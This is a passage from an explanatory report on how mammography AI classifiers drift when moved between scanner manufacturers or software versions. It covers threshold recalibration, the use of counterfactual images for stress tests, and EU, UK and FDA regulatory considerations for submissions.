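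Schurz and colleagues measured what happens when a programme sets the threshold on one manufacturer's images and uses it on another's. They chose each threshold so that the AI system would detect as many cancers as two radiologists reading together. The table shows the relative change from the results with a threshold set on the correct manufacturer's images.

| System | Philips threshold on GE: cancers detected | Philips threshold on GE: false positives | GE threshold on Philips: cancers detected | GE threshold on Philips: false positives |
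|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | −30.0% | −78.2% | +33.4% | +442% |
| AI-2 | −13.1% | −39.2% | +10.6% | +62.9% |
| AI-3 | −32.5% | −70.2% | +33.0% | +436% |

A 442% increase means more than five times as many false positives. AI-2 was much less affected than the other two systems, and a buyer would want a stress test to reveal such a difference. The Philips and GE images came from different regions of Sweden, but the women were similar in age and breast density, so the researchers do not consider patient differences the main cause.

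All three systems separated cancers from healthy breasts better on Philips images than on GE images, whereas the system in the Swiss programme did worst on Philips. The scanner models may have differed between the two countries. Still, a tester cannot assume that different classifiers will do badly on the same scanner, and has to repeat the test for each one.

### Correcting the threshold without labels

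A clinic can often detect such a shift without knowing who has cancer. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) compare a classifier's scores on the new scanner with its scores on the old one, then replace each new score with the old scanner's score at the same percentile. This applies the percentile formula for one-dimensional counterfactuals to the classifier's scores instead of the images. The replacement keeps the cases in the same order, so it cannot change the AUC.

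Researchers trained a cancer classifier on British mammograms, set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner, and tested it on three scanners it had not seen. The AUC did not fall much on any of the three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. On an IMS Giotto scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.295 before the correction and 0.651 after it. On a Siemens and a GE scanner, the index hardly changed, because the shift had raised one measure about as much as it had lowered the other. The Giotto images were also the only ones from Hungary, so the scanner may not account for the whole difference.

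About 250 cases from the new scanner were enough for the correction. Training a generator takes far more, so a hospital with enough images from the new scanner to train one can instead check its classifier's score distribution directly, with much less work.

However, matching the scores assumes that the disease is about as common on the new scanner as on the old one. In Zech and colleagues' study, 34.2% of radiographs at Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, a far higher share than at the NIH. If a classifier flagged 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai, matching would make it flag 34.2% at the NIH too, and it would wrongly flag at least 33 of every 100 radiographs there. Roschewitz and colleagues state this limitation and suggest resampling the old cases to match the new prevalence, if the hospital knows it.

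Counterfactual images could help here because they keep the patients and the prevalence the same. A tester could compare the scores of the original images and their counterfactuals, and attribute the difference to the scanner edit. If the edits were incomplete, a threshold corrected using those scores would still be wrong. None of the four mammography studies above used counterfactual images, so they don't show whether a counterfactual test would have predicted the drift.

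### Changes that the generator does not simulate

Software updates are a particular problem because they can change a machine's images without the hospital replacing the machine. A generator trained to reproduce the appearance of "Selenia Dimensions" images averages over all the software versions in its training data. Developers could record the version as an additional image parent, but the generator would still need images taken after the update to learn the new version's appearance.

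Roschewitz and colleagues imitated an update by sharpening the images, which immediately changed the balance between sensitivity and specificity. This shows that sharpness affected the classifier, but not that an actual update would sharpen images by that amount. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examined a real update to ultrasound software that measures the stiffness of breast masses. Some models worked across the old and new versions, while others generalised poorly.

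In the London deployment, the machines, the patients and the human readers had all changed over about eight years. A generator can alter several recorded attributes together, as Stammel and colleagues did with scanner and sex. It cannot simulate a change in the readers, although the London researchers judged the system's recall rate against the readers' rate. It also does not capture a new referral policy unless the policy affects something recorded in the training data.

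Image size and the number of views are also practical obstacles. Google's system rejects mammograms smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels and needs four standard views of each woman. Existing scanner generators produce far smaller mammograms, one view at a time, and a test would need the scanner change to be consistent across all four views.

Records from clinics could eventually show how well stress tests predict drift, but few have been published. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019. They note that the literature contains few accounts of monitoring such algorithms in practice.

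### Law, guidance and research tools

The system in the Swiss study had a CE mark, which is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union requirements, and its licence covered all three machines. Blum and colleagues write that neither the programme nor its radiologists initially knew how much the scores differed between machines. Even when a classifier is authorised for several machines, one threshold may not suit them all.

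In the European Union, the binding texts are the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices, but a classifier also has to comply with the rules of the service that uses it. The national breast screening programme requires two human readers, and Kelly and colleagues point out that its guidelines would have to change before an AI system could replace one of them.

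According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA authority over software functions only if they meet the Act's definition of a device. The definition excludes, for example, software for hospital administration and software that merely stores or converts certain data. A classifier that detects cancer is a device, but a generator that a developer uses only to test the classifier would probably reach the FDA as part of the evidence for the classifier, not as a separate device.

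The FDA also publishes guidance, which describes the agency's current thinking but creates no legally enforceable duties, according to *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, a January 2026 briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for AI-enabled devices and how they should manage those devices over their lifetime. The copy published by the consultancy Innolitics defines a model broadly, as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from new input data. An early 2026 copy of the FDA's list of planned documents still had the final version on the B-list, the lower of its two priority groups.

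The FDA's guidance on planned updates is already final. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, specifying future changes to the AI software and how it will validate them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan exactly.

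Such a plan might allow a manufacturer to adjust the threshold for each new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues stress that developers would have to agree such a procedure with regulators and include human oversight. Counterfactual images could help identify in advance which scanners are likely to need a new threshold. Real images from those scanners would still be better evidence that the new threshold works.

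M-SYNTH and VICTRE, the FDA's simulation projects for breast imaging, are research tools. Their publication does not commit the agency's reviewers to accept a test on synthetic images as evidence for a particular product. A developer who wants to rely on counterfactual images could use the Q-Submission programme to ask the FDA beforehand whether it would accept them. Ballard Spahr notes that the agency encourages manufacturers to use the programme to discuss change control plans early.

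### What a credible submission would contain

The recommendations below are inferences from the research on counterfactual testing and clinical drift, not a regulator's checklist.

The submission should first state precisely what the manufacturer claims. "The classifier is robust to scanner changes" is too vague to test. A more useful claim is that, at a fixed threshold, the recall rate on a Senograph 2000D stays within two percentage points of the rate on a Selenia Dimensions. Because this claim is about the size of an effect, supporting it requires real images from both machines. Synthetic images with good controls may be enough to support a claim that the classifier is sensitive to scanner changes.

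A reviewer would also need to know what data the generator was trained on. The manufacturer should report how many training images came from each scanner and software version, which hospitals supplied them, and which patient characteristics were not recorded. It should confirm that none of the training images came from patients in the test set. It should also report the success rate of the edits separately for each scanner.

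For the null intervention, the submission should give the number of answers that change at the clinical threshold, as well as any measure of image similarity. If a classifier recalls 5% of women on the original images and 7% after a null intervention, the generator alone has increased recalls by 40%. A manufacturer whose generator returns the originals exactly should report a substitute control instead.

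The checks on labels depend on the diagnosis. For breast density, the submission should include radiologists' blinded ratings of the original and converted images. For cancer, a radiologist should check that the lesion is still visible after conversion. If it isn't, the manufacturer needs real images to show whether the lesion would also be invisible on the target scanner.

At least one real shifted cohort should accompany the synthetic results. Recall rates are relatively easy to compare because they require no diagnoses. With 1,000 women and a recall rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval extends about two percentage points either way, which is enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. The manufacturer can also compare the whole distribution of scores. If the median score falls from 10 to 9 on the counterfactual images but from 10 to 3 on real images from similar patients, the generator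 has probably missed most of the scanner's effect.

Measuring sensitivity requires many more women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that getting within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The Philips machine in the Swiss study had 33 cancers. A manufacturer with so few could still report how well synthetic and real results agree, but should give the uncertainty and not claim that the classifier's sensitivity is unchanged.
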